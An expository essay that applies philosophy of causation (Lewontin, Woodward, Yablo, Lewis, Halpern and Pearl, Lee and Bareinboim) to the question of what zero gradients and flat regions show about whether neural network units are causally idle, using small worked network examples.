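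Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Here Y is the individual's trait, μ is the population mean, G is the average for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction between genotype and environment, and e is the remainder. Lewontin calls this a local analysis because the averages depend on which genotypes and environments the population contains. A different mixture gives a different result, even if the norm of reaction is the same.

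Suppose that at T degrees, one genotype of a plant grows to 10 + T centimetres and another grows to 2T − 10. Both average 30 centimetres over temperatures spread evenly from 10 to 30 degrees. But in a population that lives at 10 to 12 degrees, the first genotype is always at least 8 centimetres taller, so an analysis of variance finds a large effect of genotype and little interaction. At 28 to 30 degrees, the second genotype is always taller.

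Lewontin also shows that giving every plant the same environment can increase the variance instead of removing the environmental part of it. If an even mixture of these plants grows at temperatures spread evenly from 18 to 22 degrees, the variance of their heights is about 3. If all of them grow at exactly 30 degrees, it is 25, because the genotypes differ much more at that temperature.

Measured norms of reaction do cross like this. Lewontin plots the results of an experiment by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at all three. For most of the others, survival varied with temperature, and many of the curves crossed.

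The genetic component of variance in a trait can be small either because the genes have little influence on the trait, whichever versions people carry, or because they have a strong influence but almost everyone in the population carries the same versions. Analysis of variance cannot distinguish these cases, just as a zero derivative cannot distinguish an output that is independent of a unit's activation from one that is only flat near the activation's current value.

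One of Lewontin's arguments applies to gradients almost unchanged. Defenders of additive models, which sum the effects of genes and environment, had called them a first approximation, like the first-order terms of a Taylor series. Lewontin replies that keeping only those terms is justified when we are interested in what happens close to the point of expansion. A gradient consists of the coefficients of the first-order terms, so the same restriction applies to it.

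Lewontin allows one exception. If genes and environment are additive, the difference between two environments is the same for every genotype, and the mixture in the population stops mattering. Additivity alone would not be enough to draw a general conclusion from a gradient at one point. In an additive function u(x) + v(z), the effect of changing x doesn't depend on z, but u can still be flat at one value of x and steep at another. A zero slope at one point shows that x has no effect at any value only if the function is also linear in x.

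### Canalisation and saturated units

Canalisation is the biological phenomenon that most resembles a flat region. Genetic and environmental differences have little effect on a canalised trait within the range of environments that has been most common in the species' history. Outside this range, the trait is sensitive to both, and according to Lewontin much greater variance appears in new environments. Researchers who studied the organism only in its usual environments would find little effect of either kind of difference.

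A saturated unit responds similarly. Its activation corresponds to the phenotype, and its inputs correspond to the genes and the environment. For example, a sigmoid unit with inputs a and b might have a pre-activation of 10 + a + b. While a and b both stay between −1 and 1, the activation stays above 0.999, so neither input appears to matter. If a falls to −10, varying b over the same range moves the activation between 0.27 and 0.73.

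The analogy is between the shapes of two response curves and doesn't extend much further. Analysis of variance describes a population, while a gradient describes one function at one input, however common that input is. The range over which a trait is canalised matches the conditions a species has usually met, whereas the flat parts of a sigmoid come from its formula, and training may or may not push a unit onto them. Biologists also have a practical reason to rely on local measurements, because they can't raise the same human genotype in many different environments, a limit that experimenters on neural networks don't face.

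### The objection that almost every connected unit is a cause

A critic could reply that Woodward's definition blocks the inference from a zero gradient to idleness only because it is too permissive. A ReLU unit might have a bias so negative that the unit is inactive on every input the network will ever receive. If the unit's weight to the output is 0.001, setting its activation to 1,000 changes the output by 1, so the unit is a cause of the output under the definition. An experimenter could also set the activation to −5, which no ReLU can produce. Few weights in an ordinary trained network are exactly zero, so almost every unit with a path to the output is a cause of it in this sense. An engineer asking whether a unit is idle usually already knows that the path exists.

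Eberhardt explains that Woodward chose this weak requirement to include causes that work only in combination, such as the fuel and the battery. But someone who calls a unit idle usually means something narrower than "no intervention would make a difference", and a useful answer has to address that narrower claim.

One way to do this is to state the range. Let D be a set of values for X and for the other variables. X is causally relevant over D if two values of X in D give different values of Y while the other variables stay fixed at some values in D. In the one-ReLU network, x is relevant over the range from 0 to 3 but not from 1 to 3. The permanently inactive unit is zero for every input the network receives, so it has no second value to compare and is irrelevant over that range.

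This makes the answer depend on D, and the choice of D needs a justification. As canalisation illustrates, the usual range may be a poor choice, because a network can receive inputs unlike any on which it was tested. The answer also depends on whether D restricts each variable separately or restricts their combinations. In the earlier network with output (h − g)², h and g are equal on every input. If D contains only the combinations that occur, h is irrelevant, because it never changes while g stays the same. If D lets each value that h takes be combined with each value that g takes, h is relevant, because the two units can then differ.

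Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, offers a way to choose a single alternative, which is to use the default state of the thing in question. If Suzy had not thrown a rock, she would have been standing there doing nothing, and if a neuron had not fired, it would have been dormant. Zero is a natural default for a ReLU unit. The default for a sigmoid unit is harder to choose, because its activation is 0.5 when its pre-activation is zero, and neither 0 nor 0.5 is clearly its resting state. The blood pressure example raises the same difficulty.

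Another reply is to keep the permissive definition but grade the causes it admits. Hall describes Woodward's view that the explanatory value of a causal relationship depends on its invariance, or stability. A relationship is more stable if it still holds when its variables take other values and when its surroundings change. In the product h × g, if g is zero on all but one in a million inputs, the effect of h on the output is very unstable. Woodward also grades causes by specificity, or how finely changes in the cause control the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what the listener hears than its on/off switch.

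These replies make the definition more useful, but they don't justify inferring from a zero gradient that a unit is causally idle. The range, stability and specificity of a causal relationship depend on the function at many values, and a derivative at one point doesn't measure any of them. At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the constant function 1 have the same value and the same slope. Over the range from 0 to 3, x affects the value of the first function but not the second.

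### Which interventions count

Woodward's definition also requires the intervention to be possible. In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner finds two incompatible accounts of this requirement in Woodward's writings. If no suitable intervention is possible, the claim that X causes Y is false according to the 2003 book but ill-defined according to a 2008 paper.

The difference matters for quantities that summarise other quantities. Suppose V contains every pixel of an image and the image's average brightness. The average can't change while every pixel stays fixed, so average brightness is not a direct cause of the network's output on the 2003 account, while on the 2008 account the question of whether it is a direct cause has no answer. Single units don't raise this problem, because a program can overwrite one activation and leave the rest alone.

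Eberhardt's problem arises even when every intervention is possible. In a simple version, the variables s, w and r can each be 0 or 1, and w is 1 half of the time. The probability that r is 1 is 0.8 if s and w differ and 0.2 if they are equal. An experimenter who can't observe w finds that r is 1 with probability 0.5 whether s is set to 0 or 1, so s seems to have no effect. But with w fixed at 0, changing s from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8.

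Eberhardt's main example is harder to dismiss. x affects z both directly and through y, and two unobserved variables also influence the system. No experiment that sets the observed variables, alone or together, reveals the direct effect of x on z. A "soft" intervention on y can reveal it by raising the probability that y is 1 under one condition from 0.8 to 0.85, without cutting y off from its usual causes. Woodward's definition covers only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. By this definition, x is not a direct cause of z relative to the observed variables, even though a scientist could detect its direct effect. Extending the definition to soft interventions would fix this, but they can be hard to carry out without already knowing the causal structure. The example also requires exact relations among the probabilities, which would rarely hold if the probabilities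 were drawn at random.

An experimenter can observe every variable in a neural network, and so can hold the background fixed and measure a unit's effect for each input separately. Averaging over a dataset can hide these effects again, because opposite effects cancel. If raising a unit's activation by 1 adds 1 to the output on half of the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half, the average effect and the average gradient are both zero.

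Soft and surgical interventions on the same unit can also have different effects over a dataset. On a single input, adding 0.1 to an activation of 0.5 is the same as setting it to 0.6. Over many inputs, adding 0.1 each time preserves the unit's response to its own inputs, while setting the activation to 0.6 each time removes that response. Large replacements can also switch on pathways that the original run did not use, and the change in the output may then come from those pathways.

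## The exact value and the side of the threshold

A variable in a flat region can still be a cause by Woodward's definition, but small changes to it have no effect, so something about it seems idle. A natural suggestion is that its exact value is idle, while the fact that the value lies in the flat region is not.

The clearest case is a unit that switches on when its pre-activation z passes a threshold of 1:

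h = 1 if z > 1, and h = 0 otherwise.

Suppose z is 5 on some input. The derivative dh/dz is zero, and changing z to 2, 6 or 1,000 leaves the activation at 1. Changing z to 0.5 lowers it to 0. The activation therefore depends on whether z is above 1 but not on how far above, so explaining the activation by saying that z is 5 includes an irrelevant detail.

### Scarlet and red

Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of proportionality, the idea that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Stephen Yablo introduced it in a 1992 paper on how mental states can cause bodily movements. In one of his examples, a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward explains why it seems better to say that the red colour caused the peck than that the scarlet colour did. Naming scarlet leaves out that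 Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. Saying that she pecked because the target had some colour is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes the idea precise by means of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. A proportional cause meets two conditions:

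- It is required for the effect, meaning that no less specific candidate contained in it screens it off.
- It is enough for the effect, meaning that it screens off every more specific candidate that contains it.

Three facts are true of z in the threshold unit: it is 5, it is above 1, and it is a number. Being above 1 was both necessary and sufficient for the activation to be 1. Being exactly 5 was not necessary, because any other value above 1 would have given the same activation, and being a number was not sufficient, because a value of 1 or below would have given an activation of 0.

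Philosophers agree less about what is wrong with a cause that is not proportional. Rubenstein surveys the options in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*. Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that the causal claim is false. Woodward holds that it can be true but explains less than a proportional one. Thomas Bontly suggests that it may be true but misleading, because listeners assume that a speaker who mentions a detail thinks it matters. Yablo wrote in 1992 that proportionality is not necessary for causation, though the more proportional candidate is normally preferable, but his later paper states it as a condition that every cause must meet.

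List and Menzies would therefore deny that z being exactly 5 caused the activation, while Woodward would accept that it did but call this a poor explanation. They have no reason to disagree about what the unit would do at any value of z.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, offers a way to state the point about exact values without first settling which causal claims are true. Fine-grained details Y are irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on a coarser variable X, if:

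- some intervention on X changes E;
- some intervention on Y changes E;
- once X has a given value, no change to Y that is compatible with that value changes E.

For the threshold unit, let S be the side of the threshold that z is on, with S = 1 if z is above 1 and S = 0 otherwise. Changing S changes h, and so does changing z from 5 to 0. But when S is held fixed, h equals S whatever value z takes on that side. The exact value of z is therefore irrelevant to h conditional on S, though not irrelevant outright, because z determines S.

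An experimenter can change S only by giving z some exact number. An intervention on a variable that summarises others can be ambiguous, because different ways of setting that variable may have different effects. Here, however, every way of setting S to 1 has the same effect on h.

Woodward's main example is a gas. Given its temperature and volume, the positions and momenta of its molecules make no further difference to its pressure, for almost every arrangement of them, so a physicist can explain the pressure without describing any molecule. Showing that several arrangements have the same pressure is not enough to establish conditional irrelevance, which covers every arrangement compatible with the given temperature and volume. Likewise, finding that z = 5 and z = 6 give the same activation would not establish conditional irrelevance.

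Woodward allows weaker versions, in which the details have almost no effect, or have none within a wide interval that includes the values most likely to occur. A saturated sigmoid meets only a weaker version, because its activation still rises slightly, from 0.9933 at z = 5 to 0.9975 at z = 6. Whether that difference of 0.0042 is negligible depends on the rest of the network, since a weight of 1,000 on the next connection would turn it into 4.2.

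### Is the exact value a cause as well?

In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro (2012) reject the requirement that a causal statement mention no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. They consider a function that gives Y = 6 only when X is 3 or 22. If X is 3, it did not have to be 3 for Y to be 6, because 22 would have given the same result. It would still be odd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6, and Woodward agrees with them.

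The objection seems even stronger for a network. The number 5 is enough to make the threshold unit's activation 1, and 5 is the number the computer compares with the threshold. The calculation has no separate quantity called "above 1".

Yablo replies that being red is part of being crimson, so the two don't compete to be the cause. The fact that a patch's crimson color is enough to make a pigeon peck doesn't show that its redness made no difference. In the same sense, being above 1 is part of being 5, and 5 is enough for the activation only because it is above 1. This reply shows that being above 1 matters, but it doesn't show that the exact value is not a cause. On that question Sober and Shapiro have the stronger argument, at least against the view that disproportionate causal claims are false.

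Hitchcock makes a related point in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* about a 32-pound picture that falls off a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. Proportionality favours the explanation that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock answers that the exact weight explains the fall just as well once we add the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. The explanation then includes both the picture's actual weight and how falling depends on weight.

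Hitchcock also prefers the exact weight because it influences other effects, such as the cost of shipping the picture. Similarly, if z feeds a second unit with a threshold of 5.5, changing z from 6 to 5 makes no difference to the first unit but switches the second one off. Woodward accepts that a model with several effects may need the finer variable. A claim that an exact value is idle must therefore specify which effect it is idle for.

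### Which alternatives count

Proportionality also depends on which alternatives a variable includes. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) criticises an earlier version of Woodward's account, which required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan passes this test, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. Likewise, z being exactly 5 looks proportional if the only alternative is 0.

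Requiring the variable to cover every possibility creates a different problem. Suppose tickling Sophie's chin or stimulating her brain would also make her peck. The most general cause is then "a red target, or a tickle, or brain stimulation", which barely explains why she pecked this time. The same problem arises in a network whose output is 1 whenever either of two threshold units is on. "At least one of the two pre-activations is above 1" is more general than "the first is above 1", but it doesn't identify which unit was responsible.

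Woodward replies that a causal claim can go wrong either by asserting a dependence that does not exist or by omitting one that does. The scarlet-or-cyan variable leaves out what Sophie does when she sees any other colour. The lumped variable leaves out the fact that its parts can change separately, since a blindfold would stop her from responding to colour but not to a tickle. This reply suits neural networks well, because an experimenter can set either unit's pre-activation without changing the other's.

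Under Woodward's revised account, having several values with the same effect no longer counts against a variable. A complete list of shades, marked with whether Sophie pecks at each, satisfies the account as well as the single word "red" does. Rubenstein observes that this appears to remove any preference for the more general cause. Woodward accepts that proportionality permits the coarser description without requiring it. Anyone who wants to know whether the threshold unit is on can therefore ignore the difference between 5 and 6, but z = 5 is not a wrong answer.

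### What a flat region supports

Suppose an experimenter has shown that h stays at 1 for every z from 2 to 10, with the rest of the network fixed. Then the exact value of z within that range makes no difference to h on this input. The result does not show whether moving z outside the range would change h. A flat region supports only the third part of Woodward's definition of conditional irrelevance, and only for one value of the coarser variable.

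The distinction also explains how an input can affect a unit, and the unit can affect the output, without the input affecting the output. Let inputs a and b each be 0 or 1, and let z = 5a + b.

| a | b | z | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Changing b moves z from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6. Neither change crosses the threshold, so h stays the same, although some other changes to z do change h. Over these four combinations of a and b, b is therefore idle with respect to h, while a and z are not. The gradient does not distinguish a from b, because when a is 1 the derivative of h is zero with respect to both.

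Philosophers have long used a similar case to question whether the cause of an event also causes that event's effects. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so the bomber presses the detonator with the left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite does not seem to have caused the explosion. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Rubenstein describes a solution based on proportionality. Pressing the detonator with either hand would have caused the explosion, and the bite affected only which hand the bomber used. Likewise, b affects the exact value of z, but not which side of the threshold z is on.

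### A two-valued abstraction

Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues developed, gives a formal test for whether a coarser variable can replace a continuous activation. The test compares the network with a simpler causal model, using a map that translates the network's values into the model's. A researcher can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the simpler model with it. The abstraction is exact if both methods give the same result for every intervention that the comparison covers.

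Take the network in the table and add an output y = 3h. The simpler model replaces z and h by the side S. For these inputs S is 1 exactly when a is 1, so its equations are

S = a, y = 3S.

Setting z to 5 in the network gives h = 1 and y = 3. This corresponds to setting S to 1 in the simpler model, which also gives y = 3. Setting z to 6 corresponds to the same intervention and gives the same result. Setting z to 0.5 corresponds to setting S to 0, and both models give y = 0. Without an intervention on z, the two models also agree on all four inputs. The abstraction is therefore exact for any combination of the inputs and any intervention on z.

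Merging values of z in this way requires that merged values have the same effects. If r stands for the other variables that can affect y while z is held fixed, the condition is:

if S(z) = S(z′), then y(z, r) = y(z′, r) for every r.

The simpler model gives a single output for each value of S, so if two values on the same side led to different outputs, it would be wrong about at least one of them. The condition applies to both sides of the threshold. A unit that outputs z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 for all larger z, fails it because 0.2 and 0.9 are on the same side but have different effects. An exact abstraction of that unit can merge all the values above 1, but must keep the values between 0 and 1 distinct. A sigmoid gives every pre-activation a different activation, so the two-valued abstraction of a saturated sigmoid that affects the output can only be approximate.

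A wide flat region on one side of the threshold does not guarantee that the abstraction is exact either. Suppose the output is y = 3h + ReLU(z − 10). Then y stays at 3 for z above 1 and up to 10, but at z = 12 it is 5, while the simpler model still gives 3. The abstraction is exact if the comparison covers only values of z up to 10.

Another unit can also make the condition fail. If y = 3h + g × z and g is 0 on the input under study, then y is 3 for every z above 1, so the exact value of z makes no difference in that range. On an input where g is 1, the exact value does make a difference, because y is 8 at z = 5 and 9 at z = 6.

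## Causes whose removal would change nothing

An experimenter might go beyond the gradient and show that no change to a variable, of any size, would alter the output on this input. The variable may still not be idle, because several variables can produce an output together even if removing any one of them would leave it unchanged.

Take a threshold unit with eleven inputs, each either 0 or 1. It fires, meaning that it outputs 1, when at least six of them are on:

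h = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ ≥ 6, and h = 0 otherwise.

In the case under study, all eleven inputs are on. Turning off any one of them, such as x₁, lowers the total from 11 to 10, and the unit still fires, but turning off all eleven stops it from firing. If each input were idle, the output would have been produced entirely by idle inputs.

Quite thorough testing could miss the inputs' effect on the output. None of the 1,023 ways to turn off between one and five of the inputs changes the output, but each of the 462 ways to turn off exactly six does.

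If we add a twelfth input, x₁₂, with a weight of zero, all twelve inputs have a derivative of zero and turning off any one of them alone changes nothing, so neither the gradient nor a test of one input at a time distinguishes x₁ from x₁₂. But only x₁₂ has no effect at all. Turning it off along with any five of the others leaves six on, so the unit still fires.

x₁ is causally relevant to h by Woodward's definition, because it changes h whenever exactly five of the other ten are on. This doesn't settle whether x₁ was an actual cause of this particular output, and the main definitions of actual causation disagree about that.

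### Lewis on dependence and influence

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause makes a difference to whether its effect occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in his theory, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have occurred without c, and c causes e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. The unit's firing doesn't depend on any one of the eleven inputs, because the unit would have fired without that input. Treating the total as an intermediate step doesn't create a chain either, because the total depends on x₁ but the unit would also fire at 10 instead of 11.

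Lewis did not think that such cases refuted the theory, because he thought our judgements about symmetric overdetermination, where several causes are present and none takes precedence, are too unclear to test a theory of causation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0, which has the same structure as the unit. They concede that we ordinarily call the cause of such a victory somewhat "diffuse".

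In 2000 Lewis replaced dependence with influence: c influences e if a substantial range of alterations to c, none of them too distant from what happened, would change whether, when or how e occurs. By this definition, x₁ still does not influence the unit's firing. Its only alternative value is 0, which leaves the unit on, and a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot fire in a different way. Setting x₁ to −5 would stop the unit from firing, but that is surely too distant an alteration for an input that is always 0 or 1.

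With a smoother unit, each of the eleven inputs does have some influence. If the activation is σ(total − 5.5), for example, turning off x₁ lowers it from 0.996 to 0.989. Because the theory sets no minimum size for the change, critics object that it counts too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when the fire happens, but Bennett says it is common sense that the rain did not cause the fire.

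### Sufficient sets and altered circumstances

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that gives the opposite answer for the eleven inputs. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Any six of the eleven inputs are enough to make the unit fire whatever the other five do, but no five are. Each of the eleven, including x₁, belongs to 252 of the 462 possible sets of six, so all eleven are causes. The twelfth input is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it.

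Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same verdict using counterfactuals. Under their original definition, from 2001, X having the value x caused the outcome, roughly, if other variables can be set so that the outcome depends on X, provided that those settings leave the outcome in place while X keeps the value x. Turning off x₂ to x₆ leaves the unit with a total of 6, so it still fires, but turning off x₁ as well stops it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, shows that a definition based on the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet.

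Allowing other variables to be altered lets in some causes that seem spurious. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Similarly, a network may contain a unit whose signal another unit multiplies by zero on the way to the output. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 update rules out this case by requiring that the outcome still occur even if only some of the alterations are made. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives whether or not A loaded B's gun.

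Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is stricter because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Since the other ten inputs are actually on, no permitted setting makes the output depend on x₁, and x₁ is not a cause by itself. However, a set of variables can be a cause if changing all of them together would change the outcome and changing fewer would not. Any six of these eleven inputs form such a set, so each of the eleven is part of 252 causes, while x₁₂ is not part of any. Halpern remarks that the things we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on this definition.

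The NESS test uses sets of six inputs that are enough to make the unit fire, while the modified definition uses sets of six that would stop it from firing if they were turned off. The two kinds of set are the same size only by coincidence. If the threshold were 3, any three inputs would be enough to make the unit fire, but stopping it would require turning off nine.

Halpern also shows that whether an input is a cause by itself can depend on the variables between the inputs and the output. In his example, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start a fire. In a model with only these variables, neither is a cause by itself. A second model adds three intermediate variables, for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", any of which starts the fire. If the first two are held at their actual value of 0, removing the lightning prevents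 the fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The same is true of the match. Two networks could therefore compute the same function, with the same gradient at every input, and still differ in whether an input is a cause by itself or only part of one.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no question with a number. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on X. The degree of responsibility of X for the outcome is

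1 / (k + 1),

or 0 if X is not a cause at all by the original Halpern-Pearl definition.

Turning x₁ off changes the threshold unit's output only when exactly six inputs are on. With eleven on, five others must be turned off first, so k = 5 and the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1) = 1/6. With seven on, k is 1 and each of the seven has a degree of 1/2. With six on, k is 0 and the degree is 1. The derivative is zero in all three cases.

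These degrees are not shares of the output, since they need not add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 when all eleven inputs are on, and to 6 when exactly six are on. A variable's degree depends on how many other variables would have to change before it made a difference, which is why Chockler and Halpern also propose it as a measure of fault tolerance. A degree of 1/6 means that the unit would stay on if any five inputs failed. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

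Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility when someone is unsure of the situation. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A similar average could describe a unit over a dataset. If all eleven inputs are on for half of the examples, and only x₁ to x₆ are on for the other half, the average degree of responsibility for x₁ is 7/12.

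### Contributions of unequal size

The eleven inputs all have the same weight, whereas the weights in a trained network differ. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Under the NESS test, Jane is not a cause, because every sufficient set that includes her dose also includes Julie's, which is lethal on its own. If Julie could have given any amount, Jane is not even part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, though she is a cause under the two earlier versions.

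If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, the modified definition would make Jane part of a cause, because Bob would have lived only if both women had given less. Dyrkolbotn asks why the causal status of Jane's act should depend on what Julie could have done instead. He prefers to count every contribution as a cause, partly because it is hard to say how much poison is enough. Few people would deny that Jane was a cause if she had given 99% of a lethal dose.

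The same dependence appears in a unit that fires when 0.5a + b ≥ 1. If a and b can each be only 0 or 1, b alone decides whether the unit fires, and a is idle over the whole domain. If b can also be 0.5, a decides whether the unit fires whenever b is 0.5. The definitions disagree about whether a contributes when b is 1, and the gradient at that point is zero either way.

### Preemption

Preemption differs from overdetermination, in which the causes have equal status, because only one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if that cause had been absent. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown.

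The usual model translates directly into a small network. Let s and b be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, let SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit, and let y be 1 if the bottle shatters:

SH = s, BH = b and not SH, y = SH or BH.

With s and b both 1, SH is 1, BH is 0 and y is 1. Turning off s turns off SH, but this turns on BH, so y stays at 1. Most people nevertheless judge that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't.

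Lewis's 1973 theory does not imply this judgement, because the shattering depends on neither Suzy's throw nor her hit. It does identify the cause when the backup withdraws earlier. Suppose one assassin shoots a dictator, while a second sees the first pull the trigger and so holds fire. By the time the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already given up, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the first assassin.

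The backup unit in a network could take its signal from SH or directly from s. If it takes its signal from SH, ablating SH switches the backup on and the output stays the same. If it takes its signal from s, ablating SH while s stays on leaves the backup off, and the output falls to 0. Without ablation, both networks give the same output for every combination of s and b.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition handles both arrangements. With BH held at its actual value of 0, turning off s makes y 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because SH is 1 and the bottle breaks whatever Billy does. An experimenter can run this test on a network by freezing the backup unit at its original activation while turning off the other path.

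Turning s off while keeping b on and the backup silent does put the network into a state that it would never reach unaided. Chockler and Halpern raise this concern about the original story, where in the corresponding state Billy throws and misses despite being perfectly accurate. If such states are allowed, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. If they aren't, her throw makes a difference only once Billy's throw is removed, so her degree is 1/2.

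### Switching

The test that works for Suzy gives an unwelcome result for switches. Let a switch S send current through one of two circuits, either of which lights a lamp:

C₁ = S, C₂ = not S, Y = C₁ or C₂.

The lamp is on whichever way the switch is set, and it seems wrong to say that the switch's position caused it to be on. But if C₂ is held at its actual value of 0, turning off S turns off the lamp, so S is a cause by the modified definition.

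Andreas and Günther (2022) argue in *Actual Causation* that this problem is one of principle. If an account handles overdetermination and preemption by testing for dependence in altered circumstances, the same test will also show dependence in switches.

Halpern discusses a railway version in which an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks later rejoin. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if one variable records which track the train takes, but it is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions if each track has its own variable for whether the train is on it. Halpern's remedy is to discount abnormal circumstances, such as a train failing to take the left-hand track when the switch points there. But it is also abnormal for Billy's accurate throw to miss an intact bottle, so the same remedy could undermine the modified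 definition's conclusion that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter.

Hall argued in 2004 that "cause" covers two concepts. One is dependence, meaning that the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. The other is production, meaning that the cause brings about the effect through a chain of intermediate steps. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered a moment later, her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on it. A gradient measures a local form of dependence, so a zero gradient is poor evidence about production.

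### A definition that combines dependence and production

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to satisfy both concepts with one definition. A value x of X causes the outcome if some other value x′ meets three conditions:

- **Dependence.** Changing X to x′ changes the outcome, if necessary together with changes to other variables. Those others must be ones that changing X would not itself affect, and no smaller selection of the changes may be enough.
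- **Production.** Some path leads from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause.
- **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then x′ would not have met the first two conditions in its turn.

For the eleven-input unit, the first condition holds because turning off x₁ and five other inputs stops the unit, while turning off fewer does not. The second holds if x₁ connects directly to the unit. The third holds because, if x₁ had been off, turning it on could not have helped stop the unit. Each input is therefore a cause.

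Switch S fails the first condition. Changing it changes both circuits, so neither circuit may be set separately, and the lamp stays on. Suzy's throw meets the condition because it doesn't affect whether Billy throws. The bottle survives only if both throws are removed, and her rock hitting the bottle is itself a cause of its breaking.

Lee and Bareinboim compare their definition with several earlier ones. In 2018, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed that a cause must produce the outcome through a chain of NESS causes, and that some alternative to the cause would not have done so. This excludes the switch, but it also excludes Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would have produced the shattering through Billy. In 2021, Beckers required only that the alternative not produce the outcome along the same path, which restores Suzy's throw as a cause but also readmits the switch. His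 2025 extension to systems that involve chance has the same effect.

| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Is each overdetermining factor a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a joint cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | No | No | Yes |
| Beckers, 2021 and 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
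| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

Lee and Bareinboim consider "no, yes, yes" correct and describe their definition as the first to give all three answers using only a standard structural causal model. These answers rest on intuition, and Lewis, for one, would not have accepted the last column as a test. Andreas and Günther had also reported success with all three kinds of case, using models that leave out some of the facts. In the preliminary version of their account, c causes e if some incomplete description leaves open whether e occurs, and adding c settles that it does. If we keep only the information that five of the unit's other inputs are on, it is open whether the unit fires. Adding that x₁ is on settles that it does.

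The verdict of Lee and Bareinboim's definition also depends on how much the model includes. In a model without the two hits, the bottle breaks if "s or (b and not s)" is true. With b fixed at 1, this reduces to "s or not s", which is also the lamp's formula when its circuits are left out. Any definition that rejects the switch as a cause must then reject Suzy's throw as well. If b remains a variable, the formula is equivalent to "s or b", which is ordinary overdetermination, and Billy's throw counts as a cause too.

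The model can separate preemption from switching only if it has intermediate variables, such as SH and BH, or an outcome that records how it came about. Lee and Bareinboim illustrate the second option with a server to which Alice and Bob each send a file. If the server keeps only the first file, Alice's, she alone causes the outcome "Alice's file". If it keeps only the last, Bob alone causes the outcome "Bob's file". If it keeps both, Alice and Bob are both necessary for the outcome. But if the outcome records only that some file arrived, all three policies are cases of overdetermination. Similarly, a classifier's top label can be overdetermined even though each input affects its exact score.

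Cases where a backup cause withdraws early remain awkward. When Billy sees Suzy throw and holds back as a direct result, Lee and Bareinboim's definition treats the case as a switch. Suzy's throw is then a cause only if the outcome specifies whose rock broke the bottle. Lewis's 1973 theory, by contrast, counts her throw as a cause.

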